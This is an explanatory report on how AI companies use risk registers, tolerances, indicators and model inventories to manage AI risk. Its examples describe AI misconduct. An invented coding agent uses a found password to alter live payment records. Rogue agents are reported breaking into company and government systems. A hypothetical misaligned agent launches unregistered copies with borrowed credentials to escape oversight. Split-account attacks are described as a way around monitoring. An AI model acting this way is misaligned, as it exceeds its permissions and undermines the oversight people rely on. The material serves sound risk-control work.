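# Risk registers, risk appetite statements and key risk indicators in AI companies

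## What the tools are and how they fit together

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a single organisation-wide process for identifying, rating, treating and reporting risks. Without it, lawyers tend to track lawsuits, the security team tracks intrusions, the finance department tracks debt, and nobody assesses all the risks together. ERM lets senior managers compare these risks and decide where money and attention should go. Its tools are a list of systems, a register of risks, a statement of how much risk is acceptable, a set of warning indicators and a reporting cycle. Companies that build or use advanced AI could apply the same tools to the misuse of a model, or to misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

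Much of the common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, is a guideline for any organisation in any sector. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and describes a process of setting the scope and criteria, assessing and treating risks, monitoring, recording and reporting. Companies cannot be certified against it because ISO offers it only as guidance. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. ISO's *Risk management* (2022), or ISO 31073, is a companion vocabulary.

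The other main source is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), which updates a 2004 framework, groups 20 principles under five headings: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. It emphasizes strategy, and says a board should ask what risks a strategy brings before adopting it, as well as what might upset a strategy already in place. COSO also warns readers not to confuse risk paperwork with managing risk, describing enterprise risk management as "more than a risk listing".

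### The terms

- An AI inventory is a maintained list of the AI systems and models an organisation builds or uses, with their purpose, owner and status.
- A risk register is the record of identified risks, with each one's owner, rating, controls and planned actions. The risk owner is the named person who answers for keeping a risk within its agreed level.
- Inherent risk is the level of a risk before anyone counts the safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains afterwards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a misuse filter, an access restriction or monitoring.
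- Risk appetite is the overall amount and kinds of risk an organisation decides to accept in pursuit of its aims. It should sit well below risk capacity, the most risk the organisation could bear before it fails or breaches a binding constraint.
- Risk tolerance is the measurable boundary for one category of risk. A risk limit is a boundary on a team's or system's activity, derived from a tolerance and checkable in daily work.
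- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that moves with the level of a risk. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard is working. Either can have an escalation threshold, the value at which someone must tell a named person or take a set action.

Risk appetite and risk tolerance are the terms people most often confuse. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) explain the difference using an email service. The appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, while the tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. An older NIST guide uses "risk tolerance" for both.

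### One risk through the whole loop

The following example and its figures are invented. A company that processes card payments has given an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, the job of fixing failing software tests. The agent may read the source code and propose changes, but it may not touch the live payment system.

The company starts with its inventory because it cannot rate the risk of a system it has overlooked. Each entry lists the agent's name, underlying model, purpose, permissions and responsible manager.

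The register comes next. It needs a specific scenario, because "rogue agent" is too vague to rate. Quinn and colleagues say a scenario should name the source of the threat, the event, the weakness, the assets affected and the harm. In this example, the agent is repairing a test when it finds a password that an engineer left in a configuration file. It logs in to the live system and alters payment records, and customers' payments fail.

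To rate the risk, the company uses logs from a trial in which the agent tried to reach the live system about twice in every 10,000 tasks. At 120,000 tasks a year, that is about 24 attempts, and the company estimates that a successful one would cost $400,000. Quinn and colleagues multiply likelihood by impact and call the result exposure. If every attempt succeeded, exposure would be $9.6 million a year, which is the inherent risk. But the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts in staged tests. That leaves 0.024 successful attempts a year and a residual exposure of $9,600.

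The head of payments engineering becomes the risk owner because she has the authority to switch the agent off. In its appetite statement, the board accepts mistakes in draft code for the sake of speed, but very little risk that software will change live payments without a person's approval. Management turns this into a tolerance of 0.05 unapproved changes a year, or one every twenty years. At the current rate of attempts, 250,000 tasks a year would use up that tolerance, so the engineering teams get a limit of 20,000 tasks a month.

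The KRI is the number of attempts per 10,000 tasks, and the KCI is the share of staged attempts that the sandbox stops. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company has to set thresholds for the two together because the tolerance and the KRI threshold determine the minimum level the safeguard must reach. If the agent's supplier ships a new model and attempts rise from two to six per 10,000 tasks, the company should expect 72 attempts a year. A sandbox that stops 99.9 per cent of them would let 0.072 through a year, which is over the tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the sandbox would have to stop just over 99.93 per cent.

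The company had set its escalation threshold at four attempts per 10,000, at which the risk would still be just within tolerance. The new model exceeds that threshold in its first week, so the owner goes to the risk committee immediately instead of waiting for the quarterly report. The committee could return to the old model, strengthen the sandbox, reduce the number of tasks, or ask the board to accept more risk and openly change the tolerance. It decides to suspend the new model until the sandbox passes the stricter test. The owner records the decision in the register, someone corrects the model version in the inventory, and the process repeats.

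The calculation assumes that every attempt to get past the sandbox has the same small chance of success, but a more capable model might find one way around it and use it every time. The old key control indicator (KCI) would then describe a safeguard that no longer worked.

### Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

The payments company had other advantages that AI companies lack when they face their most serious risks. It would bear most of the loss itself, it could afford the loss, and it had logs from which to estimate how often the loss would occur.

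Both ISO standards cover risks "faced by organizations". Quinn and colleagues say the primary purpose of ERM, in public and private bodies alike, is to safeguard the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) gives a contrasting example, in which a terrorist develops a biological weapon with the help of an AI system and society at large bears the harm, while the developer bears little of it.

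A company's limited ability to pay widens the gap between its own expected loss and society's. If a developer is worth $5 billion and a scenario that would do $500 billion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss to society is $500 million a year. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year. A register that rates risks by their cost to the company would understate this one a hundredfold and rate it the same as an equally likely scenario that did $5 billion of damage. Risk capacity doesn't correct this, because it marks the point where the company fails, and most of the damage lies beyond that point.

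Insurers can also price fire risk because there have been many fires, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate how often they will occur. As AI Frontiers points out, a new model arrives every few months and can make the previous calculations obsolete.

ERM can still address public harm. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a company can make public safety one of its objectives, and harm to outsiders then belongs in the register. Product-safety standards already define risk in terms of harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the medical-device standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whatever the manufacturer's objectives. AI Frontiers suggests borrowing from environmental risk assessment, where specialists routinely weigh several kinds of harm to outsiders.

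In ordinary ERM, the most senior leaders set the risk appetite, and the board challenges it and agrees to it. Campos and colleagues argue that for frontier AI the tolerance should express what society will accept, and that regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process. They cite aviation, where the US regulator requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until AI has such a regulator, they want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public on it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This seems right, but a developer that sets its own tolerance still has the incentives in the $5 billion example.

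### Frontier developers and their rules

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The payments company above is a deployer, which means it uses someone else's model and can see much less of how that model came to behave as it does.

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published early ones. Campos and colleagues count thirteen more companies that agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish theirs by February 2025.

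Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. Some companies set one threshold for each kind of risk, and others set several. OpenAI, for example, has "high" and "critical" thresholds.

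The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and commits signatories to write and follow a framework for severe risks. These frameworks began as company policy, and signatories can now use them to meet a legal duty.

### How a safety framework compares with the ERM tools

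In an October 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards. Some of those frameworks have since changed. The memo's comparison follows the stages of the ISO process, and the table rearranges it by tool.

| ERM tool | Nearest part of a safety framework | What is missing or unclear |
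|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | None in the comparison | Frameworks deal with frontier models, not with everything a company runs |
| Risk register | A fixed list of severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattack | A systematic search for risks not yet on the list |
| Risk owner | An officer or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | An owner for each risk; in most frameworks, a commitment of resources |
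| Inherent and residual risk | Tests of a model's abilities; at Microsoft, a comparison before and after safeguards | A route from test results to likelihood and severity |
| Appetite and tolerance | Capability thresholds, in part | A stated probability or amount of harm |
| KRI | Test scores and early signs of dangerous ability | How several results combine into one judgement |
| KCI | Checks on safeguards at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | The same requirement at every company |
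| Reporting and escalation | Review by senior management, sometimes by the board | What the reviewers look at and how they weigh it |

Some of these gaps may exist only in companies' public documents. Ziosi and colleagues worked from published policies, and they acknowledge that companies may record internally much of what those policies leave out.

The comparison also found features of the frameworks that are missing from the general standards. Several frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 does not explicitly address. Some include testing by outside parties. Microsoft and Anthropic begin with a light assessment and go deeper only if it finds warning signs, which is a sensible way to limit expensive tests. The frameworks also name safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, that rarely appear even in ISO's guidance on AI risk.

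The row for appetite and tolerance is the hardest to fill in. Ziosi and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the frameworks' version of risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge whether a risk matters. Campos and colleagues class them as KRI thresholds, which they distinguish from risk tolerance. The second reading fits most of the frameworks better. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company usually adds safeguards and carries on, as it would with a warning indicator. A tolerance is a limit the company has committed not to cross. Meta's thresholds came closer to a tolerance, because Meta tied them to the choice between stopping development, withholding a model and releasing it. Campos and colleagues, writing in early 2025, found no developer that had explicitly stated a tolerance in their sense. Each developer's choice of safeguards still implied one, but most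 outsiders could not tell what it was.

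## Inventories of AI systems and models

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. ID.me uses AI for this, including biometric identification, but IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had not known. The IRS's AI inventory did not list ID.me's AI, so anyone using the inventory to rate risks would have missed it. GAO recommended that the IRS list such tools and put them through its AI oversight process. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an organisation builds an inventory and where the work goes wrong.

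### Building the list

An organisation first has to decide what counts as AI, and that decision can change how long its inventory is. In 2023, US government guidance required agencies to include every regression model, meaning any formula fitted to past data, however simple. The 2024 guidance dropped that requirement, so an agency's inventory could shrink even if its software stayed the same.

An organization also has to decide what counts as a single entry. The IRS built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to select returns to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS put all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries, which is the better approach because the programs reach different taxpayers and the consequences of a mistake may differ.

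The next step is to find the systems, and the simplest method is to ask staff. The IRS sent requests across the agency in October 2024 and August 2025. Asking fails when people don't realise that the question applies to them. The criminal investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools for gathering online information about suspects, but none was in the inventory. The officials responsible knew about the AI oversight process but not that it covered contracted tools. Some also worried about revealing investigative methods. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, detailed list for sensitive tools.

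An organisation can also search its contracts for AI. As of May 2025, IRS procurement officials had not reviewed existing contracts for AI and had thousands of documents to go through. They said a keyword search may miss AI because contracts describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology the supplier uses. An official who had tried such a search in a pilot still thought it was feasible. Companies can also look for payments to AI suppliers, network traffic to those suppliers' servers, and API keys, which are the credentials that let a program call a model run by someone else.

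A useful entry records the system's purpose, its owner, the supplier and exact model version, the data it handles, the people it affects, its risk tier and the date of its last review. The risk tier is a rough rating that determines how much scrutiny a system gets, while the risk register holds the more detailed scoring. GAO found at least one fault in each of 62 entries in an inventory that held 126 active uses. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed.

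After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS team in charge of the inventory accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, arguing that a partial entry was better than none. Such an entry does help with discovery, because someone can follow it up, but it doesn't contain enough information to set a risk tier. The team had also suspended the quality reviews that would have filled in the missing details.

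The last task, keeping the inventory current, is ongoing. IRS policy requires owners to register a system as soon as managers approve resources for it, and to update the entry every year and whenever something important changes. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool wasn't added to the inventory until June 2025.

When a supplier runs the model behind an approved system, the model can change without any action by the customer, and the system's owner may not know. This happens because many suppliers let customers call a model by a general name that always points to the newest version. The customer can ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also log the model identifier returned with each answer and raise an alert when the identifier differs from the one in the inventory.

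### Bank model inventories

Banks have kept such lists for years because they rely on models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. In the United States, the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. It defined a model broadly and did not expressly exclude spreadsheets or fixed rules, according to a comparison of the old and new texts by the consultancy Management Solutions.

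On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. Under the guidance, an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together, including risks from data or assumptions that several models share. But regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, which they expect to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

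The new, narrower definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software. A footnote also excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. The US guidance on model inventories therefore currently covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but doesn't specifically address an AI agent that can move money. A bank must rely on its own risk management to decide how to govern generative and agentic AI. The OCC announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) for a request for information about banks' use of these systems.

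The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023 for firms approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The first of the five principles asks firms to adopt a common definition of a model and keep a comprehensive inventory, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The Bank of England confirmed in 2025 slides that the expectations apply to all types of model, including AI and machine learning.

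Firms have found it hard to widen the coverage of their inventories. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together the heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies, and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classified and listed their models. Ten firms are a small sample, but the Bank of England heard similar concerns. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February report that members of its industry forum discussed how SS1/23 applies to the parts of an AI system, such as its prompts and the retrieval layer that fetches documents for it. The Bank recorded that in June members said most uses combine several models and components, and that a supplier or team can update one without the others. They wanted governance to cover the whole system. An inventory with one line per model would not show how the components connect.

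Two general standards extended the practice beyond banking in 2023. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems and resource it according to their risk priorities. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI and, unlike ISO 31000, allows companies to seek certification. Its controls include documenting the data, tools, computing resources and people that an AI system depends on.

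### The US federal inventories

The largest public inventory is the US government's. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI and publish the lists, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, combines the lists.

The latest edition, published on 14 April 2026 and covering 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI. Reports differ on how much the total grew because they use different figures for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives OMB's comparison, a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which makes the rise about 69 per cent.

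Neither figure measures growth in the use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman said that actual use had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The agency had started to include research projects. On the higher 2024 baseline, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. The list also includes retired systems, about 9 per cent of the total, and omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

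Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact, meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. These uses must meet minimum risk-management standards. The year before, agencies had put 16.5 per cent in the equivalent class, which then covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the class. Nine of them were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave the reason that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

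Another 110 entries belong to types of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part. She would ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which would be easier to apply and harder to evade. An agency that removes the high-impact label no longer has to meet the minimum standards, so it has a reason to read "principal" strictly. Several agencies revised their lists around the April 2026 deadline for meeting those standards, and some removed the label. They may have been correcting honest mistakes, but outsiders can't tell from the published entries.

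Brookings found that the entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most entries in the whole inventory did not explain how the agency had obtained or developed the system, so a reader could not find every use that relied on a particular supplier. Some agencies also left out the identification numbers that let readers follow a system from year to year when its name changes.

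Earlier audits had found similar results. For fiscal year 2022, GAO judged that five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about each AI use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, MeriTalk reported in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses.

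Missing systems are harder for auditors to count than blank fields, because nobody has a complete list to compare the inventory with. GAO found omissions from the IRS's inventory by reading other documents and interviewing staff, so there may be others it did not find.

### What the lists miss

Unapproved use of AI by staff, often called shadow AI, is the hardest use to find by asking. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account leaves no purchase order and may have good reason not to report it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine reports a 2025 survey by ISMS in which 37 per cent of respondents named shadow AI as a concern and 54 per cent said they had adopted AI too quickly. The article's author belongs to the organisation that ran the survey and gives no sample size. The 37 per cent figure measures concern, and actual use may be higher or lower. Network logs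 can reveal some shadow AI use on company devices, but not on an employee's own phone.

AI features inside bought software cause a different problem, because the company approved the product before the feature existed. An update can add automatic summaries to a meeting program, so that a product listed as ordinary software now uses AI to process confidential conversations. Some federal agencies now publish a separate list of commercial AI products, which includes features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), an agency must still report every high-impact use individually. This division is sensible because the same chatbot might draft a party invitation or summarise the evidence in a benefits claim.

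Agents can be hard to inventory through periodic reviews because many run only briefly. If a company's software starts 200 agents a day and each runs for three hours, an average of 25 are running at any moment. A reviewer who counts them on the last day of a 90-day quarter would find about 25 of the 18,000 that ran during the quarter. Participants in roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026) warned that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems multiplied.

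The company can instead register the template it uses to start the agents, including the permissions, model and owner that every copy shares, and record individual copies in an automatic log. This works as long as the copies stay alike. If an agent can give itself new tools or write instructions for other agents, the template no longer describes what is running.

### The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

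In June 2026 many companies had to find out at short notice which AI models they depended on. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Zafar reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access.

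National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what affected companies should trace. The table sorts those tasks by inventory field and adds other fields a customer would have needed to decide what to do next.

| Inventory field | What a customer needed to know | Where the usual entry falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and model version | Which systems call either model | "Claude" is too vague; the entry needs exact names, aliases, routing rules and fallbacks |
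| Purpose and owner | Which work has stopped, and who can change the system | Usually enough, if the owner's name is current |
| Data | Whether a substitute model may receive the same data | Permission may apply only to the original supplier or model |
| Risk tier and last review | Whether the substitute needs a review before use | The last review covered the old model |
| Affected people | Whom the interruption harms | Omits the staff who use the system, and their nationality |
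| Indirect suppliers | Which bought products call the models on the customer's behalf | Not among the usual fields |
| Substitute model | What can take over, and whether anyone has tested it | Not among the usual fields |

Recording the exact model version would have helped most. A system that normally used another model might have called Fable 5 only on busy days, through a fallback rule that sends requests to a second model when the first is unavailable. Its owner could honestly have said that it did not depend on Fable 5. The different names also made it easy to miss that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5, with certain safeguards lifted. A company that kept one as a backup for the other still depended on a single model.

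A record of each user's nationality would matter if a future order left the service running for some users, since the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. It would not have preserved anyone's access in June, because Anthropic cut off all customers. Nationality is sensitive information, and most people who consult an AI inventory don't need to see it, so a company could keep it in its personnel system and link that system to the inventory when an order requires it.

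The federal inventories would have been a poor guide here because they list uses, so a reader can see that an agency has a document translation tool without learning which model it runs on. Bank inventories start with the model and can lack detail on how people use it. A customer needs both lists, linked so that it can look up Fable 5 and find every affected use, or look up a use and find its model and substitute.

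The Infosecurity Magazine article argues that companies with this kind of visibility could respond faster and with less improvisation. That is plausible, but the article does not compare how customers with and without good inventories fared. An inventory would have shortened the search for affected systems, but a company would have had a tested replacement only if it had already paid for one. The dependence also worries governments. On 18 August, the UK commissioned an urgent review of the economic and security risks of losing access to advanced US models.

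### Keeping track inside a developer

A frontier developer has a similar problem, with many more copies to track. It saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at different stages of training. Saving one every six hours for 90 days would produce 360. Staff then train some of these further for specific uses, remove safeguards from others to test them, and connect several to internal tools. A list of released products would omit nearly all of these models, although an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it or it acts against its developers' intentions.

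An inventory needs a separate field for each model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, so a single risk rating could not have described both. The developer also needs a record of which employees and internal programs can run each version. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and a developer without such a record would have had to cut off everyone's access to comply.

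Developers should record which checkpoint produced each test result. If a developer tests one checkpoint for its ability to help with cyberattacks and then trains it for another month before using it, the score applies to an earlier version of the model. An inventory entry that lists each checkpoint's parent and any training since the last test shows when a score is out of date, which gives staff a reason to test again.

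A developer can build agent registration into the system that grants permissions, so that an agent without an entry in the inventory gets no access to code, data or computing. But any inventory that relies on agents and their users to declare themselves is less reliable if agents are misaligned. A misaligned agent that started copies of itself with borrowed credentials would not register them. The developer therefore needs a second record that the agents cannot edit, such as the data centre's measurements of chip use. If the chips ran for 10,000 hours and the registered jobs account for 9,600, someone has to explain the other 400. The developer can also use the total from the second record to calculate monitoring coverage, which is the share of its agents' activity that it monitors.

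## The risk register and how its entries are scored

Once a company knows which AI systems it has, it can use a risk register to record what might go wrong with them. The quality of the register is limited by how well the company searches for risks. Companies search by working through published lists of risks, holding scenario workshops, reviewing incidents and testing systems without a fixed plan.

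### Finding the risks

The easiest place to start is a published taxonomy of known risks. Campos and colleagues want a frontier developer to consider every risk in the literature. They would let it leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer records why. This strict rule makes sense for a general-purpose model. Under safety standards, a company begins with a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards offer little help here because they were written before such models existed.

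In a scenario workshop, people who know different parts of a system work out how it could cause harm. Oil companies usually fill their registers in a joint meeting with contractors and partners, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum engineering magazine's summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. In one kind of workshop, the pre-mortem, participants imagine that a disaster has already happened and work back to its causes. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a pre-mortem of a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer still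 controls. These two causes need separate entries in a register.

Incident reviews start from harm that has happened or nearly happened. In 2026, according to Harvard Gazette, rogue AI agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in the United States and Australia. Any company that runs similar agents can ask whether its own could do the same. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, tracks reported incidents and sorts them by cause, type of harm and developer. But the worst scenarios have never happened, so a company that relied only on incident reviews would miss them.

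In open-ended red teaming, testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour without limiting themselves to categories chosen beforehand, so they can find risks that are not on any list. Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to do this, and want developers to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only by using what it learned in training. Once users can supply long technical documents, that assumption is wrong and the developer has to revise its scenario.

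### Writing an entry

A good entry states its scenario as a cause, an event the cause may lead to, and the harmful consequence that would follow. The cause suggests how to prevent the event, the event is what staff should watch for, and the consequence determines how serious the risk is.

Campos and colleagues propose a six-field register template for AI developers. The table applies it to an invented developer with three models on the market. The template begins after a risk has been identified, so the table adds a risk statement, a link to the inventory and a note on the evidence.

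| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk statement (added) | Because monitoring checks each account separately, a criminal group could split an attack across many accounts and use the model to break into hospital systems, which would stop treatment and injure patients |
| Models (added) | All three; the ratings refer to the riskiest |
| Risk owner | M. Larsen, head of misuse safeguards, who can restrict access to any model |
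| Risk level | Chance of such an attack in a year: 10% before safeguards (inherent), 0.8% after (residual); the tolerance is 1% |
| Key risk indicator (KRI) | The model completes 42% of a fixed set of staged break-ins |
| Mitigation status and key control indicator (KCI) | Monitoring covers every account and stops 92% of staged split attacks |
| KRI/KCI mapping | If the model completes under 30% of break-ins, monitoring must stop at least 75% of attacks; from 30% to 60%, at least 90%; above 60%, at least 98% |
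| Action plan | By 30 November, two engineers link accounts that share payment details; in January, outside testers repeat the staged attacks; the February model stays unreleased until monitoring stops 98% |
| Evidence (added) | Eight outside experts estimated the inherent risk, with answers from 2% to 30%; next review in January or after any real attack |

The mapping comes from the company's estimates of inherent risk, which are at most 4, 10 and 50 per cent in the three ranges. Monitoring that misses 25, 10 and 2 per cent of attacks respectively would leave a residual risk of 1 per cent in each case. The company mentions the February model in the action plan because it expects the model to complete 65 per cent of the break-ins. Campos and colleagues recommend making such forecasts from scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the resources used to train it, so that safeguards are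 ready in time. Without the plan and its dates, the entry would prove only that the company had known about the risk, and critics say many registers do little more than this.

The template records the risk level of only the riskiest model, but three equally risky models could together carry up to three times the risk of one. Campos and colleagues intend the register to keep all employees informed, but this entry describes a way to evade the company's monitoring. It would be safer to give most staff a summary and restrict the details. The owner field holds one name, which is harder to choose when a risk involves several teams.

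### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Many registers use a much simpler rating. Staff assign a risk's likelihood and impact each to one of five numbered bands, then multiply the two numbers. The result corresponds to a cell in a grid called a risk matrix. A green cell usually means that the company accepts the risk, a yellow cell that it should watch the risk and reduce it if possible, and a red cell that it must act. ISO's risk standards and the main oil-industry standards all recommend matrices.

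Multiplying likelihood and loss scores can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 100 in five equal bands, with likelihood in per cent and losses in millions of dollars. A 39 per cent chance of losing $39 million falls in band 2 on both axes and scores 2 × 2 = 4. A 1 per cent chance of losing $99 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, so it ranks higher. But the first risk has an expected loss of $15.2 million, about fifteen times the second's $0.99 million. This happens because band numbers show only order, so a loss in band 5 isn't always five times a loss in band 1. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives a similar example with fuel leaks.

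The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between bands happen to fall. If the boundary between bands 2 and 3 moves from 40 to 38, the risk that scored 4 now scores 9 and ranks above the other risk. The direction of numbering can also change the ranking. A risk in band 3 on both axes scores 9 and outranks one in bands 2 and 4, which scores 8. If the company numbers the bands from the top, so that a low score is bad, the two risks still score 9 and 8 but their ranking reverses. According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 petroleum papers that recommended matrices and found that five numbered the bands this way.

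The mathematical case against risk matrices goes back to Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. He also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless", meaning less accurate than choosing at random, when severe events are rare and mild ones common. In his example, each axis is split into low and high, and every risk's frequency and severity add up to the same number. Suppose that number is 0.75 and the line between low and high is 0.5. A risk with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium because it is high on one axis, but multiplying the two gives only 0.09. A risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its product is 0.14. With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one.

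Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether a matrix misranks real risks when the severe ones are rarer. They rated twelve infections that could spread through donated blood in Canada and that fit this pattern. The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, although the largest low risk was a thousand times the smallest. It misranked risks only after the researchers added invented infections that followed the same pattern. These results support the matrix only weakly, because the researchers assigned the severity scores by judgement and none of the real infections rated above medium. The pattern, which worried Cox, is also likely among AI companies' risks, since minor harms from AI are common and the most severe have yet to occur.

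Different people can also give the same risk opposite ratings. According to ISO's own guidance, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, ratings tend to vary between raters and cannot be added together. If a register lists ten routes to the same epidemic and rates each one low, the matrix doesn't show that the combined risk may be high.

The top impact band causes the most trouble for AI developers because it usually has no upper limit. JPT describes a matrix that gives its highest impact score to any loss above $20 million. A loss just over that threshold would score the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil-well blowout. A developer using this matrix might enter a 1 per cent annual chance of an outage costing $25 million and a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic costing $5 trillion. Both would go in the same cell, with the lowest likelihood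 and the highest impact. Yet the expected loss from the epidemic is $5 billion a year, 20,000 times the $250,000 expected from the outage.

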